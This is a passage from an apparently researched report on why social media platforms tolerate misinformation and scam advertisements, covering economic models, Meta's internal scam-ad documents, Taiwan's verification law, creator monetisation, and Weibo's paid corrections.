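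In *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, Sasaki and Langbort (2024) calculate how strict a popular platform can be before a deceptive news source leaves and takes followers with it. The source wants people to believe a claim whether or not it is true. Suppose such claims are true 30% of the time. The source always reports the true ones, and it reports some of the false ones as true. Its followers know how often it lies and still believe it as long as it doesn't lie too often. With one choice of numbers, the limit is lying about roughly 64% of the false claims, and at that limit the source convinces the people it reaches 75% of the time.

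If the popular platform bans all lying, the source can stay and convince people 30% of the time, or move to a lax rival and convince a smaller audience 75% of the time. It will stay if its audience on the rival would be less than 40% as large. If that audience would be 60% as large, the popular platform has to let the source lie about roughly 21% of the false claims to keep it.

The popular platform has room to be strict because many followers won't leave the platform their friends use. If followers can use both platforms, the popular one can enforce any rule without necessarily losing them, since they can follow the source elsewhere and keep their accounts, though they might spend less time on it. Sasaki and Langbort leave advertisers out because, in their model, advertisers who want stricter rules would only make it easier for the platform to be strict.

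Users do sometimes leave a platform in large numbers. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) studied academics who moved from Twitter to Bluesky, a smaller rival, and found that leaving spreads like an epidemic when people can try a new platform easily enough. But most users may be less ready to leave than these academics, who have unusually strong networks, keep the same public identity on every platform, and moved during prominent disputes over how Twitter was run. The threat of losing users who dislike what a platform leaves up can also push it towards stricter rules.

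However, when careful users leave, the platform may treat its remaining users worse. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a less attractive rival. Each chooses how much harmful content to show, meaning content that keeps people on the platform longer but makes them worse off. Careful users consider this harm when choosing a platform, while naive users ignore it.

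Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users are naive, and that people spend 60 minutes a day on a platform that shows as much harmful content as possible but 40 minutes on one that shows only as much as careful users will accept. Without a rival, the dominant platform does better to keep everyone, at 40 minutes per person, than to keep only the naive users, which would average 0.6 × 60 = 36. If a cleaner rival appears, the careful users will stay only if the dominant platform reduces harmful content to a level at which people spend 30 minutes. Because 30 is less than 36, it now does better to let them go and show the naive users as much harmful content as it can. In the full model, the rival also shows harmful content when it can, and with an intermediate share of careful users both platforms vary their strategies unpredictably.

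If careful users are rare, the dominant platform always shows the maximum amount of harmful content, and strengthening its rival helps nobody. If there are enough careful users and the dominant platform has a large advantage, it shows little harmful content and keeps all users. Banchio and colleagues therefore recommend combining competition policy with efforts to make users more aware of the harm.

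The model covers harmful content in general, not misinformation specifically. Its assumption that some users overlook the harm probably fits misinformation well, because people who believe a falsehood can't take its harm into account. Its assumption that harmful content holds attention is less certain for falsehoods, and if they don't hold attention, neither platform would have a reason to show more of them.

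### Showing falsehoods only to people who agree

A platform also decides who sees a post. In *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024), users can share an article, ignore it or call it out as misinformation. They enjoy having others reshare what they shared, but they lose some reputation if others call it out. Everyone can see how reliable an article appears, but not whether it is true. The platform controls who receives articles from whom and tries to maximize engagement.

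When an article is reliable, the platform connects everyone so that it can spread widely. Restricting an unreliable article to like-minded people limits how far it can spread, but those people are inclined to believe it and unlikely to object. If the article is unreliable enough, the platform gets more engagement by creating a "filter bubble", in which people receive articles mostly from others who share their views. A filter bubble becomes more likely as society becomes more polarised or the article more divisive.

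In the threshold formula, the bubble preserves r and probably reduces L, since fewer people see the falsehood and complain. A platform could therefore value an accurate detector and use it to choose who sees a false post instead of removing the post.

This result assumes that users reason perfectly from what they know and that the platform cares only about engagement. Acemoglu and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that platforms such as Facebook were fairly indifferent to misinformation, at least before regulatory pressure increased. But Facebook was already giving publisher quality some weight in its ranking, so it wasn't completely indifferent. In 2020, untrustworthy content was concentrated among about a quarter of American Facebook accounts, as the model would predict, but the same pattern would appear if those users had simply chosen to follow such sources.

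Acemoglu and colleagues also warn of an "implied truth" effect, in which removing only some false articles can make users more confident in the ones that remain. They derive it for removals ordered by a regulator, but it could also occur when a company removes posts voluntarily. If the company's detector misses half of all falsehoods, users who trust the detector may believe that half more readily. The company's L might not rise, because those users may never discover that they were wrong.

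### When self-interest is enough

A platform will pay for detection voluntarily if L exceeds r + c by enough to cover the cost of finding false items, including the cost of its mistakes. Spam and fake accounts often meet this condition. Users recognise and dislike much of the spam, advertisers don't want to pay for fake viewers, and software can find many fake accounts without judging whether any claim is true. According to Liu and colleagues, Zuckerberg said in 2019 that Facebook would spend 5% of its revenue, or $3.7 billion, on moderating content of all kinds, although US law protected it from liability for most of what its users posted.

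For misinformation, L is likely to be large only if users find out that a post misled them, blame the platform and can easily leave or use it less. People comparing products or looking for a job may find out quickly, and a platform that depends on them has good reason to check what it shows. The woman who put off surgery may never connect the growth of her tumour with the tea video. Even users who find out won't affect the company much if the falsehood brings in more revenue than they do, or if the company expects politicians to punish it for correct decisions.

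A company that uses detection may still choose a threshold that is wrong for everyone else. A 95% threshold would remain right after counting the harm to outsiders only if a wrongful removal did them 19 times as much harm as a missed falsehood. That might be true of a disputed claim about a government, where removal could silence legitimate criticism, but it is very hard to believe of a fake cancer cure.

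## Scam advertisements at Meta, where the trade-off is documented

A fraudster who buys an advertisement pays the platform directly, so the platform can estimate what it would lose by refusing the sale. Meta has made such estimates. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described them in November and December 2025, in stories based on internal documents that now appear on the website of The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents give a selective and distorted view of the company's approach and disputed several of the points below.

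### How much revenue came from scams

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The banned goods included illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", and said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower because many of the advertisements counted were legitimate. He declined to give the new figure.

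A few months later, Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said at a London advertising conference that "real scams" might have accounted for 3% to 4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). The larger figure, she said, also included suspicious advertisements and some from honest businesses that scammers seemed to have copied.

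The two sides' figures for scams alone are fairly close. Amin's percentages come to between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion. An internal document that Reuters saw put annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion, or 4.3% of the total. The 10.1% is therefore a poor estimate of what Meta earned from fraud, but Meta's manager accepts that the sum may have been several billion dollars.

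Meta also estimated that users saw 15 billion of these higher-risk advertisements a day. If both estimates are right, Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand showings, far below the global median price of about $11.62. This may be because scammers mostly reach people in countries where advertising is cheap, or because the two estimates are rough.

Outside estimates depend heavily on what the researchers count. *Meta scam ads*, a study by Norton, which sells security software, examined 14.57 million advertisements in the European Union and Britain over 23 days. Nearly 31% led to a scam, phishing page or malware, but these made up only about 2.8% of impressions, so most of them evidently reached few people. However, according to the internal documents, anyone who clicks on a scam advertisement is likely to see more, because Meta's system is designed to match advertisements to people's interests.

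The harm to users may be much larger than the revenue. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that one in three scams that succeeded in the United States had involved a Meta platform. The estimate includes scams that involved no paid advertisement.

### When Meta acted against an advertiser

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. This threshold alone doesn't prove a financial motive, but Reuters also found that Meta was more lenient towards some of its bigger spenders. A small advertiser had to receive at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

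This isn't conclusive either, because an account that runs 100 times as many advertisements will collect more strikes even if it is no more dishonest. But after 500 strikes, it is hard to explain the delay by uncertainty about whether the account was breaking the rules.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted questionable advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as scams. "We have specific revenue guardrails", the manager in charge wrote. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

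His reply has some support. Earlier in 2025, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together brought in $67 million a month, or about $400 million over six months, three times the supposed limit. But Meta may have subtracted what other advertisers would pay for the same slots, so the removals could have cost it much less. Either way, a manager was telling staff to be cautious about enforcement because of its effect on revenue. That is more direct evidence of a trade-off than outsiders have for ordinary misinformation.

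Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Staff worried that a sudden fall would disrupt the company's business projections. Most of the planned reduction was to come in the first year, and the 2027 target was still more than half of the 2024 share.

Fines were too small to change this calculation. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to a document from November 2024, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. According to the same document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was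 company policy. He said Meta fights scams because neither users nor honest advertisers want them, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

That fall is encouraging, but user reports are an imperfect measure. People may stop reporting scams if nobody responds, and in 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* makes a similar objection and adds that no platform publishes how common scams are, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta is worse than its competitors.

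### How a penalty bid works

Since 2024, Meta has made likely scammers below the 95% threshold pay more to win an advertising auction, a policy it calls "penalty bids". This makes fraud less profitable and lets honest advertisers win more often, but Meta also earns more from the scam advertisements that still run.

Suppose three advertisers want the same thousand impressions. A suspected scammer bids $30, an honest shop $20 and a restaurant $12. In a simple auction, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Meta could apply a penalty by counting only part of the scammer's bid. (The bids and penalties are invented, and Meta's real auction is more complicated.)

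| | Winner | Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Suspected scammer | $20 |
| Small penalty: 80% of the bid counts | Suspected scammer | $25 |
| Large penalty: 50% of the bid counts | Shop | $15 |
| Ban | Shop | $12 |

With the small penalty, the scammer's $30 bid counts as $24, which still beats the shop's $20. But because only 80% of what the scammer pays counts, the scammer now has to pay $25 to match the shop. The user still sees the scam, and Meta earns $5 more than it would with no penalty. With the large penalty, the scammer's bid counts as $15, so the shop wins and pays $15. The user sees the shop's ad instead of the scam, but Meta earns $5 less than with no penalty.

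In practice, rival bids vary, so the same penalty would stop some scam advertisements and raise the price of others. The higher prices would offset some of the revenue lost from the advertisements that were stopped. Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that testing showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, Meta gave up some revenue, though probably less than it would have lost by banning the same advertisers.

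The table also shows a cost to honest businesses. The shop pays $15 while the scammer is bidding, but would pay $12 after a ban. In a lawsuit against Meta, the law firm BLB&G (2026) alleges that suspected scammers push up auction prices and displace legitimate advertisements. The size of any such effect would depend on how often a scammer is among the top bidders.

A penalty makes most sense when the software is unsure whether an advertiser is breaking the rules. An honest business with a 40% score can keep advertising, although it pays extra for being wrongly suspected. A penalty makes less sense when Meta already knows that an advertiser breaks the rules. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, violated its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging Beijing Tengze more. It told Reuters that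 it later cut ties, but didn't say when.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta's largest experiment in stricter enforcement involved advertisers in China. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but allows Chinese companies to advertise on them to people abroad. These companies brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, over a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

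In the second half of 2024, a special team cut that share to 9%. The difference is worth about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 revenue, although honest advertisers would have replaced some of it. Meta then asked the team to pause its work. A document attributes this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team and temporarily lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, the banned share was back to about 16%.

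Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, quotes another reply in which Stone said the teams had doubled their target for reducing scams. Reuters couldn't establish what Zuckerberg's involvement was.

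The figures show that Meta could halve banned advertising within months, and that much of it returned once the special effort ended. Poor software therefore can't explain the whole problem. But the figures don't prove that Meta stopped the crackdown to protect revenue.

Revenue clearly influenced a later decision. In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking advertisements in one month. Most of the money came through accounts controlled by large partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and another replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said these figures weren't final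 and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Rob Leathern, who oversaw the verification of political advertisers at Facebook until 2020, thinks this is bad business as well as harmful. He told Lazarus that advertising becomes less effective for everyone when people stop trusting it. That loss would build slowly across all advertisers, whereas a team that closes a large account can see the lost revenue in the next month's figures.

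### What advertiser verification would cost

Verification means checking an advertiser's identity before accepting its advertisements. It doesn't show whether a particular advertisement is honest, but it makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return and easier to find out who paid. One internal analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. (Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they are created.)

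Reuters reports that Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion. It also estimated that blocking those who remained unverified could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Unverified advertisers supplied 45% of its revenue that year, so even in the worst case Meta expected to keep about nine-tenths of that money, presumably because most would pass the check or others would take their place. Managers also feared that if Meta verified everyone, fewer businesses would pay for its existing subscription, which offered a verified badge and better customer support for up to $349.99 a month.

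According to the documents, Meta decided to adopt universal verification only where the law required it, though it could have done so in any country in under six weeks. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. He also said that Meta had rejected one outside supplier because its checks took too long, regardless of cost.

Google's example suggests that a large advertising company can afford verification. Google began introducing identity checks for all advertisers in 2020, and its *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* says these checks cover more than 98% of the advertisements people see. Google may have different customers and lower costs, so this doesn't show that Meta's estimates were wrong.

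Meta has since moved in the same direction. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of its revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and Meta (2026) promised in March to reach 90% by the end of the year. It says the remainder will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But if scams are 3% to 4% of revenue, all of them could fit within the unverified 10%, so the target's effect on fraud depends on how well Meta identifies risky advertisers.

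Regulators may also find it hard to check whether a platform has improved. In 2024, Japanese officials were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make verification compulsory. Meta's staff identified popular search terms, repeated the searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. They wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Japan didn't impose the rule, and Meta used the tactic in other countries.

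Stone said this was not misleading because Meta also removed the advertisements from its platforms. Those removals did protect users. But if Meta removes scam advertisements more thoroughly from the results of searches that officials run than from elsewhere, officials will underestimate the amount of fraud.

### Taiwan's verification rule

Taiwan provides a natural experiment because a change in the law, not a researcher, determined where Meta had to behave differently. Taiwan began requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers in 2023. Meta asked for more time, and regulators remained dissatisfied with its response. In 2024, regulators told the major platforms to verify all advertisers. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024).

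Meta staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. About 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products, which implies total revenue in Taiwan of about $1.9 billion. Fines on fewer than 11,000 advertisements would have exceeded that revenue. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried to comply.

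A threatened fine of this size works even if regulators catch very few advertisements. Suppose a scam advertisement earns Meta $50. A one-in-3,600 chance of a $180,000 fine would cancel the profit, so Meta would want to block the advertisement if it thought the risk was any higher.

The rule seems to have reduced scams in Taiwan, but estimates of the effect differ greatly. Reuters reports that in Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry said that stricter rules had reduced investment scam advertisements by 96% over a year, and those impersonating someone by 94%. But the ministry's figures cover a year in which Taiwan also introduced its own scanning system, a public reporting site and other measures, and they count only two kinds of scam, probably the ones it was pursuing hardest. Meta's figure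 is therefore the better estimate of what verification does alone, while the ministry's figures suggest what a determined government might achieve by combining it with other measures.

Part of the reduction came from scam advertisements being shown in other countries instead. Many advertisers ask Meta to show the same advertisement in several countries. When Meta blocked one in Taiwan, its system showed it more often in the other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff wrote that advertisers who faced verification in only one country "will shift their harm to other countries".

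In a test in November 2025, Horwitz placed advertisements asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's system blocked them in Taiwan and Singapore, which both require verification, but more than 20,000 people saw them in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

This rerouting is an externality between countries. Taiwan's rule protects its residents but exposes people elsewhere, who had no say in it, to more scams. The increase is hard to notice because Taiwan provides only about 1% of Meta's revenue and the displaced advertisements are spread over many larger markets. A briefing for Zuckerberg warned that regulators in those markets might respond with rules of their own. If enough of them did, scammers would have fewer places to advertise and Meta would recover less of the lost revenue, so each new rule would do more to reduce scams overall.

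Taiwan has imposed much smaller fines than it threatened. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that it fined Meta NT$15 million, about $500,000, in June 2025 after officials flagged 23 cases in which Facebook hadn't properly disclosed who paid for an advertisement. That is about $22,000 a case. Taiwan fined Meta another NT$5 million twice in August 2026, once over its duty to deal with scam advertisements. Meta replied that it had handled over 99% of reported links within the required 24 hours, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

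Opposition politicians think the government is too lenient. According to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, they complained in September 2026 that fines averaged only NT$31,000 (about $1,000) a case, that 90% of scam advertisements came from Meta's platforms, and that fraud losses had reached NT$164.3 billion over two years. They want to make the government look weak, and the losses include fraud that has nothing to do with advertisements. Still, a 96% fall in certain advertisements doesn't mean a 96% fall in the money people lose. Meta may also become less careful if it learns that the fines are a small fraction of what it once feared.

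### The European Commission's preliminary finding

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of these advertisements had produced billions of impressions in the EU.

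The Commission criticises Meta's precautions rather than any particular advertisement. It says Meta didn't properly assess how likely or serious the risk was, such as from AI-generated videos of public figures appearing to recommend investments, and that the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. It also says Meta did too little to detect fake accounts posting scams in large numbers and didn't give users adequate tools to report them. If reporting was difficult, a fall in user reports is even weaker evidence that scams have declined.

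The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the advertisements it runs, for example through verification. It also suggests sharing warnings with banks and giving human reviewers enough training and resources. Meta, however, is reducing its number of moderators.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it fights scams because they hurt the people and businesses that rely on it, and that in the past year it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams. Meta had said in March that it took down 92% of the 159 million before anyone reported them, but these figures don't measure how many scam advertisements it missed.

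Meta can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would exceed $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. That is far more than the $1 billion in penalties Meta once expected, and a larger share of revenue than the 4.8% it thought verification might cost. But the Commission may impose a much smaller fine, or none. In August, Poland had asked it to fine Meta €250 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250M*), which is about nine hours of Meta's worldwide advertising revenue.

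### How far this carries over to other falsehoods

Meta gives up a sale when it removes a scam advertisement, but not when it removes an ordinary user's false post about vaccines or an election. The billions Meta earned from scams therefore can't be used to estimate what it earns from misinformation.

Fraud is also illegal, and few people will defend a fake investment scheme, whereas many political falsehoods are legal and have powerful defenders. Meta can demand identification from businesses that want to advertise, but demanding it from everyone who posts would endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

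Scams are usually easier to verify than other misinformation, since a celebrity can say whether she endorsed an investment and a victim can show that the money has gone. But a platform's rules can still fail to cover them. When police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included offers of 80% off a designer brand and advertisements for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a presentation that Reuters saw. If a company's rules don't cover about three-quarters of what the police consider fraud, they may well cover even less of the false information about immigration or the side effects of a drug.

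Some of the evidence concerns unpaid content. Meta estimated that its users encountered 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, meaning scams without an advertisement, such as hoax dating profiles and false cures promoted in cancer groups. The valid reports that Meta mostly ignored in 2023 were also about messages from fraudsters, not advertisements. Meta earned nothing directly from those messages, so advertising revenue can't be the main reason it neglected them. A more likely reason, which applies equally to health misinformation, is that investigating reports costs money and the victims bear most of the loss.

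Meta's priorities in 2022 fit this explanation. It classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams upset public figures and advertisers and so threatened engagement and revenue. A false health claim that doesn't embarrass an important customer might get as little attention as an ordinary scam did.

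Scam advertising and misinformation overlap most when somebody spreads misinformation to sell something. If a man buys an advertisement claiming that his herbal tea cures cancer, Meta can identify him as a customer and would lose his payment by rejecting the advertisement. Neither is true when a woman who believes him shares his video, although the advertisement or the video could lead a patient to put off surgery.

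## Payments to people who post and pressure from advertisers

A man who posts a false video about his herbal tea makes money when people buy the tea. If the platform shares its revenue with users, he could also earn money from the video's views. This revenue sharing is called monetisation. Most of the money comes from advertisers, who may not know what they are funding. Some advertisers have withdrawn their spending to try to change what platforms allow.

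### How platforms pay for views

Science Feedback reports that YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that have over 1,000 subscribers and over 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. It also reports that in July 2025 Facebook began merging its payment schemes into one that also covers photos, text posts and stories, which can take less work to make than videos, and that TikTok's Creator Rewards Programme broadly pays people based on how well their videos perform. By August 2026, TikTok required at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about low-quality AI-generated content.

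In July 2023, X began sharing revenue with paying subscribers who had at least 500 verified followers and five million impressions in three months. Mercante (2026) points out in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that these subscribers could earn money even by copying other people's posts or deliberately making readers angry. Platforms usually also require paid accounts to follow their content rules, but how much they pay depends on the audience, not on whether a post is true.

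Posting costs almost nothing and hardly anyone can predict which posts will spread, so someone who wants a large audience does best to post a great deal and see what works. Margolin and Wang (2025) call this "propagation hunting" in *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media*. They cite a Wired report that people in a single town had registered more than 100 pro-Trump websites full of sensational false news during the 2016 campaign.

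Suppose, using invented numbers, that one post in a thousand earns $500 and the rest earn nothing, so the average post earns 50 cents. A writer who spends $15 worth of time checking each post will lose money on average. Someone who generates false videos for 10 cents each will make an average profit of 40 cents per video. A thousand of these videos cost $100, and the chance that at least one earns $500 is 63%. To make this unprofitable, the platform would have to refuse payment for more than 80% of the false posts that succeed. If each post cost only 0.1 cents, about the cost of writing a false article with the cheapest language models, the platform would have to refuse payment for more than 99.8%.

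However, the platform needs to check only the posts that are about to earn money. Spending $15 to research one post before paying out $500 would add 3% to the cost. Researching every post that software flags, by contrast, could cost a large platform more than its entire advertising revenue. X pays every two weeks, which leaves some time for the research. The check can stop the payment, but people will already have seen the post.

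Withholding payment also doesn't deter a propagandist who only wants to spread a message. Margolin and Wang propose requiring anyone who wants a post to spread widely to attest that it is true and accept some liability for the harm it causes. If attesting to a false post carried an expected cost of $1, posting a thousand of them would cost $1,000 more. They expect little effect on most people, who rarely seek a large audience. They haven't tested the idea, though, and it would work only if somebody could identify the person behind an account and make them pay. It might also silence a careful doctor who can't afford a lawsuit.

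### Whether unreliable accounts get paid

Science Feedback and its partners looked for signs that accounts in their European study were earning money. They checked only accounts that they had classed as credible or unreliable and that appeared to meet the audience and activity requirements for payment.

| | Credible accounts that appear monetised | Unreliable accounts that appear monetised |
|---|---|---|
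| YouTube | 100 of 111 (90%) | 83 of 103 (81%) |
| Facebook | 73 of 144 (51%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

On YouTube, the researchers counted a channel as monetised if at least three of its last ten videos showed advertisements. On Facebook, they used the company's published lists of accounts that had signed up to carry advertisements in their videos. They found no usable data for the other four platforms. In January 2026 they asked all six how much individual accounts earned, but had received no reply when they published.

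Science Feedback concludes that the platforms' policies for withholding payment aren't working as intended. On YouTube, being unreliable does seem to make little difference to whether a channel is paid. The gap between reliable and unreliable channels is about nine percentage points, only just larger than could easily occur by chance with so few channels. Facebook's gap is much clearer, but the lists leave out payments for photos and text posts, and Facebook was phasing out the payment schemes they covered.

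An advertisement on a YouTube video also doesn't prove that the channel gets a share of the revenue. Since 2020, YouTube's terms have allowed it to show advertisements on channels that it doesn't pay. According to *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that change hands and reappear with a new purpose, outsiders can't reliably check whether a channel is monetised. So the 81% is better evidence that YouTube earns money from these channels than that it pays them.

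YouTube can also withhold advertisements from individual videos. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) identified 182 channels with advertisements on some videos but none on others, even after 30 or more visits to those videos. Science Feedback's method would count a channel as monetised even if YouTube had removed the advertisements from seven of its last ten videos. An account needed only two false posts to count as unreliable, so the advertisements may have appeared on its accurate videos.

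A platform's revenue depends on how it withholds payment from a channel. Suppose the advertisements on a video bring in $100, of which the channel would receive $55. If the platform removes the advertisements, it loses its $45 share. If it leaves them up but stops paying the channel, it keeps all $100. A platform that cares only about profit would therefore leave the advertisements up and stop the payments, and could then earn more from a false video than from an accurate one with the same number of views.

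It is harder to show that payments increase the supply of falsehoods. *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2024) compared about 10,000 random American videos from the month before TikTok introduced a new payment programme in May 2023 with about as many from the month after. The programme paid only for videos longer than a minute. Videos became slightly longer overall, so people seem to have responded to the money, but the paper found no specific effect on conspiracy videos. Such videos made up only about one in a thousand of the longer videos in the main dataset, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest change. It also couldn't show what people would do after a year of learning which videos paid best.

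### X's rules on fake war videos and original content

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, AI-generated videos of captured American soldiers and burning embassies spread on X. On 3 March, X said that anyone who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* notes that people could still share the videos. Tress's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* reports that X said it had identified dozens of accounts spreading them.

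About a week later, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told the news agency AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with the videos. One account that had bought X's premium subscription posted a fake video of the Burj Khalifa in flames and ignored a request from X's head of product, Nikita Bier, to label it. The video received more than two million views. Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, who report these examples in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, asked X how many accounts it had stopped paying and received no answer.

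A week is too short to judge the rule, and nobody knows how many fake videos people would have posted without it. Its effect could only be limited, because many people who post such videos aren't in the payment programme. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher at Cornell Tech, called the rule reasonable but doubted that X could catch most of the fake videos while wrongly penalising few people. People can strip a video's metadata, and relatively few posts receive a Community Note, a correction that volunteer users write and rate. The rule also doesn't cover real footage of an old war posted with a false caption.

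X has since changed what it pays for. In the spring of 2026 it cut payments to accounts that mainly repost other people's material and began testing ways to pay the original authors, according to MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*. In September it replaced revenue sharing with a new scheme. According to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, the company now bases payment on how many different premium subscribers see a post in their main feed. Posts earn nothing if they are copied, automated or misleading, or have a Community Note that users rated helpful. The rule on war videos still applies.

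Paying only for views by subscribers makes it more expensive to inflate a post's audience with fake accounts, since each one needs a subscription. Refusing to pay for copied posts should also make propagation hunting less profitable. But until somebody flags an invented story, the scheme could favour it over an accurate summary of other people's reporting, because the summary may not count as original. X hasn't published figures that would show whether the share of money going to false posts has fallen.

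### Rewarding accuracy

Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, pays users to correct misleading posts. Users submit corrections, and Weibo displays those it approves. Since May 2025, it has paid 5 to 50 yuan (about $0.70 to $7) for the first approved correction on a post. It can also give users who correct a misleading post advertising revenue that the post earned.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, compared the 90 days before and after the change. They projected earlier trends forward to estimate what would have happened without the payments:

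| Daily average | Before | After | Expected without payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing corrections | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 |
| Corrections written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
| Corrections on display | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

People wrote about 140% more corrections than expected, and the average quality, as scored by a language model, didn't fall. But the number on display didn't clearly increase. Lin and colleagues recorded which corrections were on display when they collected the data, so they would have missed any that Weibo had displayed earlier and then removed, or that vanished when somebody deleted the post. They also found only corrections that were publicly visible through hashtags and similar markers.

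Still, the results suggest that paying for more corrections achieves little if the platform doesn't review and display them. One contributor compared submitting a correction to buying a lottery ticket, and another reported thousands of hostile comments. Some users worried that the rewards encouraged copied or misleading corrections, so a platform may have to check for people abusing this system too.

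Platforms could also reward accuracy without spending money. The researchers who proposed rewarding accurate posts surveyed social media users, and 51% agreed that they would reshare something potentially inaccurate if they thought their network would find it engaging. They also built a simulation of Facebook with a "Trust" button next to the "Like" button on posts. Participants were more likely to click Trust on accurate posts than on inaccurate ones, even when an accurate post went against their politics.

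The researchers tested how feedback changed what people shared. Participants who received likes increasingly shared interesting posts, even inaccurate ones. Those who received trusts shared accurate posts more often, even boring ones, and shared fewer falsehoods. The effect was stronger after feedback on 80 posts than on 16. In a related experiment, people rewarded for sharing misinformation kept sharing more of it after the rewards stopped, so the habits that platforms have already encouraged may persist for some time.

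No major platform has tried the button. In a simulation, nobody has a product to sell or a group of followers ready to click Trust on everything they post. The button also measures whether people believe a post. Participants in the experiments judged accuracy fairly well, but a woman who believes the tea cures cancer would presumably click Trust on the video, and so might thousands of others. The experiments also could not show whether the button would reduce the time people spend on a real platform.

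### Whether advertisers know what they fund

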